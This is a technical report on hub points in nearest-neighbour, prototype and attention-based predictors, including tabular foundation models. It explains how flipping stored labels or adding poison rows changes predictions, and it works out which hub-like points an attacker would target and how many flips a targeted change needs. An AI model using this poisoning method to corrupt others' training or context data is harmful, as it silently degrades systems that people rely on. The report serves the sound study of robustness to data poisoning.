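# Hub points in nearest-neighbour-like prediction and the poisoning of their labels

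## How stored examples decide a prediction

Nearest-neighbour methods in statistics and machine learning label a new item by comparing it with stored items that already have labels. For example, a mail filter might keep a few thousand old messages marked as spam or legitimate. When a message arrives, the filter finds the stored messages most similar to it and copies the label that most of them have. Samworth (2011), in *Optimal weighted nearest neighbour classifiers*, traces the idea to work by Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges in 1951 and by Thomas Cover and Peter Hart in 1967. Tabular foundation models also work in a similar way. These are pretrained networks that predict the label of a table row from labelled rows supplied alongside it, and Biloš, Wilson and colleagues found in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) that they behave much like nearest-neighbour rules.

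These methods rely directly on stored labels, so a wrong label can produce wrong answers. The number of wrong answers depends partly on the geometry of the data and partly on how the method combines the neighbours' labels into a prediction. Geometry matters because in many datasets a few points, called hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of a large share of all queries, so a wrong label on a hub can affect many predictions.

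### Three votes, one formula

Write the stored examples as points x_1, …, x_n, each a list of numbers (its features), with labels y_1, …, y_n. Together they form the context, which in classical methods is simply the training set. A query q is an item whose label the predictor has to supply. A voting rule gives every context point a weight w_i(q) of zero or more. The weights add up to 1 for each query, and each label c gets the score

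S_c(q) = the sum of w_i(q) over all points with y_i = c.

The prediction is the label with the highest score. Everything specific to a particular vote lies in the weights.

In the k-nearest-neighbour vote, w_i(q) = 1/k if x_i is one of the k context points closest to q, and 0 otherwise. Samworth calls the equal weights arguably the most obvious defect of the method, since the k-th neighbour counts as much as the nearest one even when it is much farther from q.

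The distance-weighted vote repairs this by giving closer neighbours more weight. *Local Distribution in Neighborhood for Classification* (2018) states the general rule and credits one version of it to Dudani. A common choice makes w_i(q) proportional to 1/d(q, x_i), where d is the distance, for the k nearest points and zero for the rest. Other schemes use only the order of the neighbours. Samworth worked out the best weights of that sort for large samples. They reduce the error in excess of the lowest achievable rate by just over 8 per cent at most, when the data have four features, and the advantage vanishes as the number of features grows. The steepness of these weights matters more for wrong labels. With p features, the nearest point gets almost 1 + p/2 times the average positive weight, so with ten features it counts nearly six times as much as a typical neighbour.

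The softmax attention vote drops the cut-off at k. It computes a similarity s(q, x_i) between the query and every context point and sets

w_i(q) = exp(s(q, x_i)) / (the sum of exp(s(q, x_j)) over all j).

In *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016) used this rule to classify images from a handful of labelled examples. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, the vectors that a neural network computes from the images. They also pointed out that their formula, a weighted sum of context labels, reduces to the k-nearest-neighbour vote when the attention is constant on the k nearest points and zero elsewhere.

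Attention can spread its weight over many stored points. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so in the plain version no point can outweigh another by more than a factor of e², about 7.4. Attention layers that use unbounded similarities don't have this limit and can put nearly all the weight on one point.

In these basic forms, all three votes compute the weights from features alone and use labels only when adding up the scores. Changing y_i from one label to another therefore moves exactly w_i(q) from the old label's score to the new one's and leaves every other contribution unchanged.

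### Five points and a query

The query is at the origin of a plane, with five context points around it, and k = 3. The last column uses weights proportional to 1/d, scaled to add up to 1.

| Point | Position | Label | Distance to q | Weight in the plain vote | Weight in the distance-weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x_1 | (1, 0) | A | 1 | 1/3 | 6/11 |
| x_2 | (0, 2) | B | 2 | 1/3 | 3/11 |
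| x_3 | (−3, 0) | B | 3 | 1/3 | 2/11 |
| x_4 | (0, −4) | A | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| x_5 | (3, 4) | B | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The plain vote predicts B, by 2/3 to 1/3. The distance-weighted vote predicts A, by 6/11 to 5/11, because x_1 has more weight than the two more distant B points combined.

The margin at a query is the votes for the winning label minus the votes for the runner-up. Here it is 1/3 under the plain vote and 1/11 under the weighted one. A label flip gives a context point a wrong label and leaves its features unchanged. Flipping x_1 from A to B makes the plain vote, which already favoured B, unanimous, and switches the weighted vote from A to B. Flipping x_2 to A instead switches only the plain vote. Flipping x_4 or x_5 changes neither vote.

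Flipping a point's label from the winning label to the runner-up lowers the margin by 2w_i(q), because the winner loses the point's weight and the runner-up gains it. Ties aside, the prediction changes exactly when 2w_i(q) exceeds the margin. So flipping a light point can change the prediction at a query with a close vote, even though flipping a heavier point may not at a query with a lopsided one.

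### Averages and exemplars

The class-mean rule takes no vote at all. It averages the n_c context points that carry label c into one representative, the class-mean prototype

μ_c = (1/n_c) × (the sum of x_i over all points with y_i = c),

and predicts the label whose prototype lies nearest to q. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, applied the rule to embeddings from a trained network. The mean is a natural representative, because no other single point has a smaller total squared distance to the members of the class. It also worked well. On a standard image benchmark with five classes and five examples of each, Snell and colleagues reached 68 per cent accuracy, against 55 per cent for the better of the two matching-network results they listed, though the choice of distance and the training on more classes at a time probably account for part of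 that gap.

Expanding the squared distance shows how the rule differs from a vote:

−‖q − μ_c‖² = −‖q‖² + 2μ_c·q − ‖μ_c‖².

The term ‖q‖² is the same for every class and drops out of the comparison. The remaining terms are linear in q, so the border between two classes is a straight line in the plane and a flat surface in higher dimensions. Every weight here depends on the labels, because a point's label determines which average it enters and how many other points share that average. Flipping one label therefore shifts two prototypes.

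On the five points above, the prototype of A is (0.5, −2) and that of B is (0, 2). Their squared distances to the query are 4.25 and 4, so the prediction is B by a narrow margin. Flipping the label of x_5, the farthest point, which neither vote used, moves the prototypes to (1.33, 0) and (−1.5, 1). The squared distances become 1.78 and 3.25, and the prediction changes to A. Flipping the label of x_1, the nearest point, leaves the prediction at B. One flip has such a large effect only because the classes are tiny; in a class of a hundred, each point has a weight of one hundredth in the mean.

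The nearest-exemplar rule keeps a subset of the actual data points in the context, called exemplars, and copies the label of the exemplar closest to q. Once the exemplars are chosen, this is the k = 1 vote over a shorter list, with weight 1 on a single point.

*Weighted Distance Nearest Neighbor Condensing* (2023) defines condensing as finding the smallest subset of a sample whose nearest-neighbour rule labels every point of the original sample correctly. Because this search uses the labels, a label flipped beforehand can change which points are kept, as well as the label that a kept point gives to queries. The paper also studies a variant that rescales distances using a separate weight for each kept point, which can widen the region of queries that one point decides.

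### An attacker who can edit the context

Points are often mislabelled by accident, but the worst case is someone choosing which ones to mislabel. The attacker considered throughout this report can change some context labels or add rows, but cannot change the model's parameters or code, the distance it uses or the value of k. In the taxonomy of NIST (2025), the US standards institute, this attacker controls part of the training data and its labels but not the model or its source code.

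*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of data poisoning, reserves "label-flip" for attacks that alter labels and leave the samples alone. NIST also uses "label flipping" for adding new training examples with incorrect labels. The difference matters for nearest-neighbour rules because someone who only flips labels cannot move the points, while someone who adds a poison row, with chosen features and a wrong label, can put it right next to a query of interest. The new row also takes weight from the others. In a k-vote it pushes out the former k-th neighbour, and in a softmax vote it enlarges the denominator and so shrinks every other weight.

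Both kinds of edit take effect without retraining. A nearest-neighbour predictor uses its stored examples at every query, so a corrupted label can affect predictions from the next query on. For comparison, *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) includes three models that the poison affects through training: a random forest, a logistic regression and the tree-based method CatBoost.

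Attackers can get this kind of access in practice. Cinà and colleagues note that many organisations take data from outside sources they cannot vouch for, because collecting and labelling data is slow and expensive. One of their real cases comes close to a pure labelling attack: extremists submitted pictures of wheeled portable ovens tagged as "Jewish baby strollers" to poison Google's image search. NIST adds that an attacker with little money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers train on.

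Other routes are possible. A contributor to a database shared between hospitals or companies may be able to edit old records and add new ones. A worker on a crowd-labelling job is given fixed items but can flip their labels. On a mail service that learns from user reports, a spammer with a few accounts could write messages and mark them as legitimate.

An attacker who can contribute training data cannot always choose its labels. Anyone can submit files to the threat-intelligence platforms that collect malware samples, but NIST points out that antivirus signatures or other external methods then assign the labels. The submitter controls only the features, so an attacker has to mount a clean-label attack.

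An attacker who can change labels must still choose which ones to flip. For support vector machines, Cinà and colleagues report that random flips can be far less effective than the best ones, and that finding the best ones is NP-hard, which in practice rules out an exact solution for large datasets. For nearest neighbours, Vartanian, Rosenbaum and Alfeld (2023) proved in *Training-Time Attacks against k-Nearest Neighbors* that finding the best place for poison is NP-hard even when k = 1 and the attacker adds a single row. Attackers therefore have to rely on shortcuts. One is to flip the labels of the most hub-like points, which requires no knowledge of future queries.

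### One query or all of them

An indiscriminate attack aims to lower accuracy on queries in general, and is measured by the drop in overall accuracy. A targeted attack succeeds if the system gets one chosen query, or a small chosen set, wrong, whatever happens on other queries. For example, a system can keep its overall accuracy while getting the one loan application that matters to the attacker wrong. NIST observes that ordinary performance monitoring usually reveals indiscriminate attacks, and describes targeted ones as notoriously hard to defend against.

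Vartanian and colleagues show that a targeted attack can change a k-vote's prediction at a given query by adding ⌈k/2⌉ copies (half of k, rounded up) of a well-placed row, regardless of the size of the context. In their experiments, the attacker knew the whole context and had a pool of 50 targets. Adding ten rows changed a k = 1 rule's predictions for more than half of the pool, both with a context of 10,000 images of handwritten digits and with one of 6,000 recordings from motion sensors.

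Indiscriminate attacks are harder. Let I_i be the average of w_i(q) over all queries, which measures how much x_i counts overall. Since the weights add up to 1 at every query, the I_i also add up to 1, and their average is 1/n. If all points counted equally, flipping 1 per cent of the labels would shift about 1 per cent of the total voting weight, which is less than most margins. This fits NIST's remark that label flipping may need a large share of poisoned samples to degrade a model as a whole.

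The shares can be unequal. In the plain vote, a point among the k nearest neighbours of every query would have I_i = 1/k, which is n/k times the average. With 1,000 context points and k = 10, that is 100 times the average.

An attacker who can choose where to add a point can come close to creating such a point, at least on a small scale. Vartanian and colleagues drew contexts of 8 to 128 random points along with ten targets, and computed the best position for a single added row. With two features per point, that row captured 27 per cent of the targets on average when the data followed a normal distribution. With 32 features, it captured all of them. An attacker who only flips labels has to work with the points already there, which nobody placed for this purpose, so the effect of a flip depends on how unequal the influence of those points is.

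## Why a few points become neighbours of many others

Researchers measure that inequality with the k-occurrence of a point x, written N_k(x), which is the number of other points in the dataset that have x among their k nearest neighbours. A dataset of n points yields n lists with k places each, so the k-occurrences always add up to kn and average exactly k. Datasets differ only in how evenly those places are spread among the points. When queries come from the same distribution as the context, N_k(x)/n is a fair estimate of the share of queries in which x has a vote.

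A hub is a point whose k-occurrence is far above k. The cut-off is a convention, and *Class imbalance and the curse of minority hubs* (2020) sets it at two standard deviations above the average. An antihub is a point that appears in no other point's list, or almost none. The k-occurrences add up to a fixed total, so when hubs appear in more lists, other points appear in fewer.

Hubness is a strong right skew in the k-occurrences. The usual measure is the skewness of these counts, which is the average of (N_k(x) − k)³ divided by the cube of their standard deviation. It is zero for a symmetric distribution and grows when a few counts lie far above the rest. Because the deviations are cubed, a few extreme points can dominate the result, so *GICDM* (2026), a paper on evaluating generative models, also uses two simpler measures from earlier work: the average k-occurrence of the top 1 per cent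 of points, divided by k, and the fraction of points that appear in no neighbour list. Both rise with dimension for Gaussian data.

Researchers noticed hubs in applications before anyone had a general explanation for them. *A Scale-Free Distribution of False Positives* (2008) described "hub songs", songs that music-similarity programs wrongly matched with a great many others. Large hubs were extremely rare, but they appeared with every type of model as long as the music was varied enough.

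Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, showed how strongly the effect depends on dimension, the number of features per point. They drew 10,000 random points, either uniformly from a cube or from a normal distribution with independent coordinates, and computed k-occurrences for k = 5 under Euclidean distance. The skewness of the k-occurrences was as follows.

| Data | 3 dimensions | 20 dimensions | 100 dimensions |
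|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform in a cube | 0.12 | 1.54 | 5.45 |
| Normal | 0.12 | 2.06 | 19.21 |

In 3 dimensions, the counts of how many nearest-neighbour lists each point appeared in looked like those of a random graph, where each point's neighbours are chosen at random. In 100 dimensions, with normally distributed data, the most frequently listed points appeared in several hundred lists, against an average of 5. Results were similar for other values of k, the number of neighbours in each list, and for most other distance measures.

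The same tendency was weaker in real data. Across 50 datasets, with k = 10, the rank correlation between the number of features and the skewness was 0.62. Skewness was close to zero for small datasets such as the iris measurements (4 features, skewness 0.13) and reached 8.8 for a collection of film reviews with 11,885 word features. Skewness also depends on the number of points, n, because no k-occurrence can exceed n − 1. In *Flattening the Density Gradient for Eliminating Spatial Centrality to Reduce Hubness*, Hara, Suzuki and colleagues (2016) drew only 1,000 normally distributed points, and the skewness for k = 10 was 2.83 even in 1,000 dimensions.

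### The advantage of the centre

Distances in high dimensions are nearly all alike, an effect called distance concentration. In standard Gaussian data, each of a point's d coordinates is an independent normal draw with mean 0 and variance 1. A point's distance from the mean averages about √d, while the standard deviation of that distance approaches 0.71 as d grows. The distance between two points averages about √(2d), with a standard deviation near 1, which is about 42 per cent of the average distance in 3 dimensions and 7 per cent in 100. When all candidates are almost equally far from a query, a small systematic advantage can determine which of them become its nearest neighbours.

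Points near the mean have such an advantage. The squared distance from a query q to a stored point x is

|x − q|² = |x|² − 2q·x + |q|².

As in the class-mean rule, |q|² is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The term |x|² is a sum of d squared normal draws, so across candidates it has mean d and variance 2d. The term −2q·x has mean 0 and variance 4|q|², which is about 4d for a typical query. The two terms are uncorrelated, so the total variance is about 6d, and a third of it comes from |x|². Because |x|² is the same for every query, a small value brings a point closer to all queries on average, while −2q·x brings it closer to some and takes it farther from others.

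Radovanović and colleagues named this tendency spatial centrality. Hara and colleagues give a short proof that it holds for any distribution. If c is the mean of the data, the average squared distance from a point x to all the points equals |x − c|² plus a constant, so the point closest to the mean has the smallest average squared distance to the rest, in any number of dimensions.

For large d, both varying terms are roughly normal, which allows an estimate of how much a central position raises a point's k-occurrence. With 10,000 points and k = 5, a point enters a query's list if its squared distance is among the lowest 0.05 per cent, or about 3.3 standard deviations below average. A point with an average |x|² meets this threshold only if −2q·x is very low, so its expected number of appearances is about 0.3. The expected number rises to about 4 if |x|² is one standard deviation below average,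 about 45 at two and about 280 at three. By this estimate, about 85 per cent of the points have an expected k-occurrence below the average of 5.

The one-third share is about the same on a line as in 1,000 dimensions, so it doesn't explain by itself why dimension matters. The distance to the nearest neighbours does change. With 10,000 points on a line, almost every query has stored points right beside it. Those points are about as far from the mean as the query is, and they are closer to the query than a central point some way off. In high dimensions no stored point lies close to the query, and its nearest neighbour is only slightly closer than many others, often because that neighbour has a small |x|².

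*Dimension Changes the Scale-Signal Channel in Nearest-Neighbor Two-Sample Testing* (2026) describes the transition precisely for Gaussian data. If the number of points N grows while the dimension d stays fixed, the nearest neighbour approaches the query, and the difference between their squared distances from the mean vanishes. If d grows in proportion to log N, the nearest neighbour stays closer to the mean than a typical point, however large N becomes. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is only about 9, which fits the clear hubness that Radovanović and colleagues found in 20 dimensions.

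Radovanović and colleagues also proved that, for two Gaussian points at fixed positions relative to the rest, the gap between their average distances to all other points grows with d once d is large enough. For example, if one point is at the average distance from the mean and the other is two standard deviations closer, the gap approaches 1, while the spread of distances from either point stays near 0.87. The theorem concerns average distances, and they left formally connecting it to the skewness of k-occurrences for future work.

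An older theorem, by Charles Newman and Yosef Rinott in 1985, covers k-occurrences directly, but only in the limit. It concerns points with independent, identically distributed coordinates. Let β be the correlation, within a single coordinate, between a point's squared differences from two other points. For Gaussian data β is 1/4, which is smaller than the one-third above because it also counts the variation in |q|². If β is positive, and first d and then n go to infinity, the chance that a given point is any other point's nearest neighbour shrinks to zero, while the variance of N_1 grows without limit. Almost every point is then an antihub, and all the nearest neighbours come from a vanishing fraction of the points. If β is zero, the distribution of N_1 converges to a Poisson distribution with mean 1, and there are no hubs.

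If n goes to infinity before the dimension does, hubs disappear in all the settings that Newman and Rinott studied. They and others played down the hubs that appear when the limits are taken in the opposite order, because early simulations suggested slow convergence, but the measurements in *Hubs in Space* show that convergence is fast enough to matter in ordinary datasets.

The calculation so far assumed that queries and stored points are equally spread out. If the coordinates of the stored points have standard deviation s and those of the queries σ, the share of the variance common to all queries becomes s²/(s² + 2σ²). Halving s from σ to σ/2 lowers this share from a third to a ninth. *A Fast and Easy Regression Technique for k-NN Classification* (2018) uses a result of this kind to argue that, for given queries, a smaller variance in the stored data means less hubness.

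In 100-dimensional standard Gaussian data, even the strongest hubs are some way from the centre. A typical point lies 10 units from the mean, and the closest of 10,000 points lies about 7.5 units away. A point exactly at the mean would be 10 units from a typical query, while the other points would average 14 units from it. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) gives a condition under which one such central point is the nearest neighbour of almost all the others. The condition becomes stricter in proportion to log n.

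### The ceiling in low dimensions

On a line, a point can be the nearest neighbour of at most two others, one on each side. In the plane the maximum is five, leaving ties aside. If two points both have x as their nearest neighbour, they are farther from each other than from x, so the directions from x to them differ by more than 60 degrees. A circle has room for only five such directions. In three dimensions the maximum is 12, since the corners of a regular icosahedron are about 63 degrees apart as seen from its centre. (Radovanović and colleagues quote 11.)

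Apart from ties, the maximum number of points that can share one nearest neighbour is the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch another sphere of the same size without overlapping. It grows exponentially with dimension. It is 240 in eight dimensions and 196,560 in 24, and the latter is more than the number of rows in many contexts.

A similar ceiling exists for every k. In d dimensions, a point can be among the k nearest neighbours of at most C(d)·k others, where C(d) depends only on d. This result, known as Stone's lemma, is the geometric step in Charles Stone's 1977 proof that the k-nearest-neighbour rule is universally consistent. Universal consistency means that the rule's error approaches the lowest achievable rate for any distribution of the data, provided k grows with the sample size n and k/n approaches zero. Collins, Kumari and Pestov (2020) set out the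 lemma in *Universal consistency of the k-NN rule in metric spaces and Nagata dimension*.

The proof covers the space around x with C(d) cones with their tips at x, each so narrow that any two points in it are less than 60 degrees apart as seen from x. In each cone, it marks the k points closest to x, or all of them if there are fewer than k. If a point p is unmarked, its cone contains k marked points, each at least as close to x as p is. The angle at x between p and any such marked point y is less than 60 degrees, so p is closer to y than to x. This gives p at least k neighbours closer than x, so x is not in its list. Only marked points can have x in their lists, and there are at most C(d)·k of them.

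On a line, the two half-lines from a point serve as cones, so its k-occurrence is at most 2k. In the plane, six 60-degree wedges are enough if each includes only one of its two edges, so the bound is 6k. The average k-occurrence is k, so these bounds are two and six times the average.

Bounds of this kind are close to the best possible. *Randomized Near Neighbor Graphs, Giant Components, and Applications in Data Science* (2017) describes placing tight clusters of k points around x in well-separated directions. Each point's closest neighbours are the k − 1 others in its cluster, followed by x, so x is among the k nearest neighbours of every point in the clusters.

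Stone needed the lemma to limit the influence of badly behaved points. If a region contains a small fraction ε of the data, its points take up on average at most a fraction C(d)·ε of the places in neighbour lists. No such limit exists in infinitely many dimensions. Collins and colleagues retell a 1979 example by David Preiss and adapt it to classification. One class is spread thinly over a continuous set, and the other sits on a countable set of points. These points are placed and weighted so that the second class outweighs the first in every small enough ball around a point of the first class, by a factor that grows without limit as the ball shrinks. Adding data therefore makes the vote worse. The nearest neighbours get closer to the query, almost all of them belong to the second class, and the rule ends up predicting that class nearly everywhere, although a fixed share of queries belongs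 to the first.

A high ceiling leaves room for hubs without producing any. Whether they appear depends on how the data are distributed.

### Intrinsic dimension and clusters

A dataset's intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of features needed to preserve the distances between its points. In real tables, it is usually lower than the total number of features because the features depend on one another. An ovarian-cancer dataset in Radovanović and colleagues' collection has 15,154 features but an estimated intrinsic dimension of just under 10, and its skewness is a modest 0.76. Across the 50 datasets, skewness had a rank correlation of 0.80 with intrinsic dimension and 0.62 with the number of features.

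They tested this explanation by shuffling the values within each column, which keeps the distribution of every feature but destroys the dependence between features, so the intrinsic dimension rises to the number of columns. The skewness of the ovarian-cancer data rose to 3.77, and that of a set of handwritten digits with 216 features rose from 0.83 to 5.49. Most of the high-dimensional datasets behaved this way, but the skewness of the film reviews fell from 8.8 to 7.2. Principal component analysis, which replaces the original features with fewer combinations of them, also supported the explanation. Skewness stayed nearly constant as the number of components fell, then dropped sharply once only a small percentage remained.

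Real data also tend to fall into clusters, so the mean of the whole dataset may lie in empty space. Radovanović and colleagues grouped each dataset with a standard clustering method and compared how well two distances predicted k-occurrence. For the 216-feature digits, the rank correlation of k-occurrence with distance from the overall mean was only −0.11, but with distance from the nearest cluster centre it was −0.69. For a set of spoken letters, the correlations were −0.31 and −0.76. Part of the difference arises because they chose the number of clusters that made the second correlation strongest. Still, the gaps are large, and the Gaussian calculation predicts hubs near cluster centres when each cluster is roughly Gaussian. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* adds that a central point can dominate a single cluster more easily than a whole database, because the paper's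 condition for dominance depends on the logarithm of the number of points, and a cluster has fewer points.

Antihubs, at the other end of the distribution, are mostly far from any centre. They overlap with outliers in the usual sense, which are points far from their k-th nearest neighbour. Another common definition counts any point in an improbable position as an outlier, and hubs are outliers too by that definition. For example, very few points in a 100-dimensional Gaussian are as close to the mean as 7.5 units.

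### Dimension or density?

Points spread evenly over the surface of a sphere have no hubs in any number of dimensions, because no position on the surface is more central than another. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) reports a skewness of 11.62 for normal data in the highest dimension it tested, and 0.37 after scaling every point to length 1, which spreads the data evenly over a sphere. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) therefore goes too far in describing hubness as a generic consequence of high-dimensional geometry that does not depend on any specific distribution.

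In 2013 Thomas Low and co-authors argued that density gradients cause hubs. Hara and colleagues explain the argument with points on a line. If the points come from a normal distribution, a point's nearest neighbour tends to lie on the side facing the centre, because points are more crowded there. If they come from a uniform distribution without edges, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be on either side. Nearest neighbours also tend to lie towards the centre in many dimensions, where the limit on how many points can share a nearest neighbour is high enough for a few points to become neighbours of many others.

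Edges produce a gradient even when the density is otherwise constant, because the density drops to zero at the border. In high dimensions almost every point is near a border. In a cube with sides of length 1, the region within 0.05 of a face contains 27 per cent of the volume in 3 dimensions and more than 99.99 per cent in 100. Radovanović and colleagues similarly consider one cube in a space filled with random points at constant density. As the dimension grows, the probability that the nearest neighbour of a point in the cube lies outside the cube approaches 1. If the data stop at the faces, the nearest neighbour of nearly every point must instead be a point inside the cube, and points closer to the centre are more likely to be that neighbour. This accounts for the hubs in the uniform data in the table above.

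Hubs require both high dimension and a density gradient, as Hara and colleagues conclude, so the dispute is narrower than it may seem. A normal distribution on a line has a density gradient but no hubs, because N_1 can't exceed 2 there. A high-dimensional sphere has no hubs because it has no gradient, and Radovanović and colleagues had already noted that "centreless" data don't produce hubs. *Class imbalance and the curse of minority hubs* adds that data without boundaries seldom arise in practice, so high dimension remains a useful warning sign for most real tables.

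Cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of points, does not always prevent hubs. It removes them from Gaussian data centred on the origin because all directions are equally common. But *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* shows that when directions cluster around an average, a point in that average direction has the same advantage as a central point under Euclidean distance.

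*Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) raises a different doubt about the dimension account. If dimension causes hubs, it is unclear why they appear among k nearest neighbours but not when a point's neighbours are all the points within a fixed radius. Part of the answer is that a fixed radius makes the relation mutual, so a point is in only as many neighbourhoods as it has neighbours. The k-nearest-neighbour rule gives even the most remote point k neighbours, which are closer to the centre and don't have it among their own k nearest. The contrast is probably less sharp than the objection assumes, though, since a point near the centre of a Gaussian also has more neighbours within a fixed radius than an outlying point does.

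In the 100-dimensional normal and uniform data of *Hubs in Space*, hubs tended to lie closer to the mean than other points. The rank correlation between k-occurrence and distance from the mean was −0.87 in both datasets. *Down with the Hierarchy* (2024), a paper on search graphs, instead concludes that hubs form at the extremes of a dataset, citing Low and co-authors for evidence. Its reasoning is that high-dimensional data lie mostly near the boundary, but if most points are there, being near the boundary doesn't explain why only a few become hubs.

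In low dimensions, however, edge effects can give points away from the centre a higher k-occurrence than central points. Reyes (2025), in *Explaining Hubness by the Expected k-occurrences*, calculated the expected k-occurrence at each position for 1,000 points spread uniformly over a square, with k = 30, and matched it with simulations. Away from the edges, a point's 30 nearest neighbours lie within a circle whose radius is about a tenth of the square's side. Near the middle, the edges have no effect, so the expected count is the average of 30. Points at an edge have neighbours on one side only, so their 30 nearest neighbours extend farther into the square, which raises the counts of points a little way inside. Reyes concludes that a central position does not necessarily bring a higher k-occurrence.

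There may also be more than one kind of hubness. In *Localized Centering*, Hara, Suzuki and colleagues (2015) studied large document collections and found hubs that seemed to come from the sample size. Moving the origin to the mean of the data removes hubs caused by high dimensionality when similarity is an inner product, but it did not remove these.

### Four meanings of "central"

A point can be "central" in at least four senses: it may have a small average distance to all the others, lie in a dense spot with close neighbours, have a high k-occurrence, or receive a large total weight in softmax attention votes. The first three largely coincide in a single high-dimensional Gaussian cloud but not in general, which can be shown with seven points on a line.

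For the last column of the table, each point in turn is the query and divides one unit of attention among the other six. The similarity of two points is the product of their positions, measured from 10. This is a one-dimensional version of the dot product common in attention layers.

| Point | Average distance to the others | Distance to nearest neighbour | N_1 | N_3 | Attention received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
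| 0 | 11.7 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 10.9 | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3 | 1.2 |
| 2.1 | 10.3 | 1.1 | 1 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 7.9 | 0 | 6 | 0.0 |
| 18 | 10.3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 19 | 10.8 | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3 | 1.2 |
| 20.1 | 11.8 | 1.1 | 0 | 2 | 2.2 |

(Points 1 and 19 tie for third place in the list of point 10.)

The point at 10 has the smallest average distance to the rest and lies almost exactly at the mean, but it is no other point's nearest neighbour because it sits in the gap between two clusters. With k = 3 it appears in the neighbour lists of all six other points, which makes it the largest hub that Stone's lemma allows on a line. Each cluster has only three members, so each member must take its third neighbour from outside the cluster, and 10 is the closest point available. It is therefore an antihub for k = 1 and an extreme hub for k = 3, so k-occurrence is meaningful only for a particular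 k. Reyes makes the same observation about k and the number of points.

Density is also a poor guide to k-occurrence. If two near-duplicates are added to the line, at 40 and 40.001, their spot becomes by far the densest in the dataset. But with k = 1, each is the nearest neighbour only of the other, so both have an average k-occurrence. Density also has opposite effects on popularity. *The Crowded Embedding Space* (2026), which studies document retrieval, describes high-density regions as hubs, but also models a document's chance of being the nearest neighbour of a given query as falling exponentially with the density around it. Both can be true because many queries may fall in a dense region and still be divided among so many points that none becomes a hub.

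Attention depends on the similarity that a network uses. In the table, most of it goes to the two outermost points, and 20.1 receives more than two units although it is nobody's nearest neighbour. The expansion of the squared distance explains the reversal:

q·x = ½(|q|² + |x|² − |x − q|²).

Ranking by dot product is therefore the same as ranking by closeness with a bonus of ½|x|² for points far from the origin, and this bonus exactly cancels the advantage that Euclidean distance gives to central points. Long vectors still get more weight overall, because the exponential in the softmax raises a point's weight for queries with very high scores far more than it lowers it for queries with very low scores. If similarity were instead minus the squared distance, each point here would give nearly all its attention to its nearest neighbours, and the last column would look much more like N_1. A trained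 network learns its own similarity, which may not resemble distances between the raw features, so a point's k-occurrence in the original table may be a poor guide to how much weight its label has.

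## How many predictions a flipped label changes

With k = 1, each query is given the label of its nearest context point. No prediction depends on more than one label, so the effects of separate flips add up. Suppose there are two classes and a point x is the nearest neighbour of 40 queries, 30 of which it labels correctly. Flipping x's label makes those 30 predictions wrong and the other 10 right, which adds 20 errors. A point that is the nearest neighbour of only 25 queries, but labels them all correctly, is a better target because flipping its label adds 25 errors.

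Radovanović and colleagues call an appearance of x in another point's neighbour list a good k-occurrence if the two points have the same label and a bad one if they don't. The best two-class attack at k = 1 flips the points whose good occurrences exceed their bad ones by the most. With more classes, the attacker can usually choose a new label that hardly any of x's queries have. The bad occurrences then stay bad, so the best targets are the points with the most good occurrences. An attacker who doesn't know the queries can estimate these counts from leave-one-out predictions, which treat each context point in turn as a query to all the others.

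Sorting the points by this count solves the flipping problem exactly, unlike the NP-hard problem of finding the best place for a new row.

### Close votes and lopsided ones

When several neighbours vote, the number of predictions changed by a set of flips is no longer the sum of the numbers each flip changes alone. With two classes and k = 5, a query's neighbours can split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, which gives margins of 5, 3 and 1 votes. Flipping the label of a neighbour on the winning side lowers the margin by 2, so changing the prediction takes three such flips after a 5–0 split, two after a 4–1 split and one after a 3–2 split. For odd k and a margin of M votes, the number needed is (M + 1)/2. Flipping the label of a neighbour on the losing side widens the margin.

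The k-occurrence of x is only an upper bound on the number of predictions that flipping its label can change. The actual number is the number of neighbour lists in which x votes with the majority and the majority leads by one vote. With more than two classes, flipping a vote for the winner lowers its margin over the runner-up by 2 if the new label is the runner-up's and by 1 if it is any other label.

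For a single target, the margin gives the number of flips required, and with two classes this number never exceeds (k + 1)/2, however large the context. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) studies the same quantity for linear classifiers. There, every label can affect the position of the decision boundary, so the smallest set of changes is harder to find, and the paper approximates it. Even so, in one example with handwritten digits, changing two labels out of thousands was enough to make the classifier classify a test image as a 4.

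### A hub that changes everything or nothing

A point's k-occurrence can differ greatly from the damage done by flipping its label. In a simple example, one point lies at the origin of a 10-dimensional space and 20 others lie at distance 1 from it, one in each direction along each axis. The outer points are the vertices of a cross-polytope, the higher-dimensional version of an octahedron. All 21 points have the same label.

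Each vertex is at distance 1 from the centre, √2 from 18 of the other vertices and 2 from the opposite one. The centre is therefore the nearest neighbour of all 20 vertices, so at k = 1 flipping its label changes all 20 of their leave-one-out predictions.

At k = 3, the centre is still in all 20 lists, so its k-occurrence is still 20, but each list also contains two vertices with the original label. These outvote the centre 2 to 1, so flipping the centre's label changes no predictions.

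Flipping the centre's label changes no predictions by itself, but it cuts every vertex's margin from 3 to 1, so one more wrong vote changes a vertex's prediction. An attacker can add that vote by flipping the label of one of the vertices, which would also change nothing by itself. How many predictions this second flip changes depends on how the software chooses among the 18 vertices tied at distance √2. If it chooses at random, each vertex is in two other vertices' neighbour lists on average, so flipping its label changes an average of two predictions. If it always takes the tied points that come first in the file, the first vertex is in 18 lists, and flipping its label changes 18 predictions.

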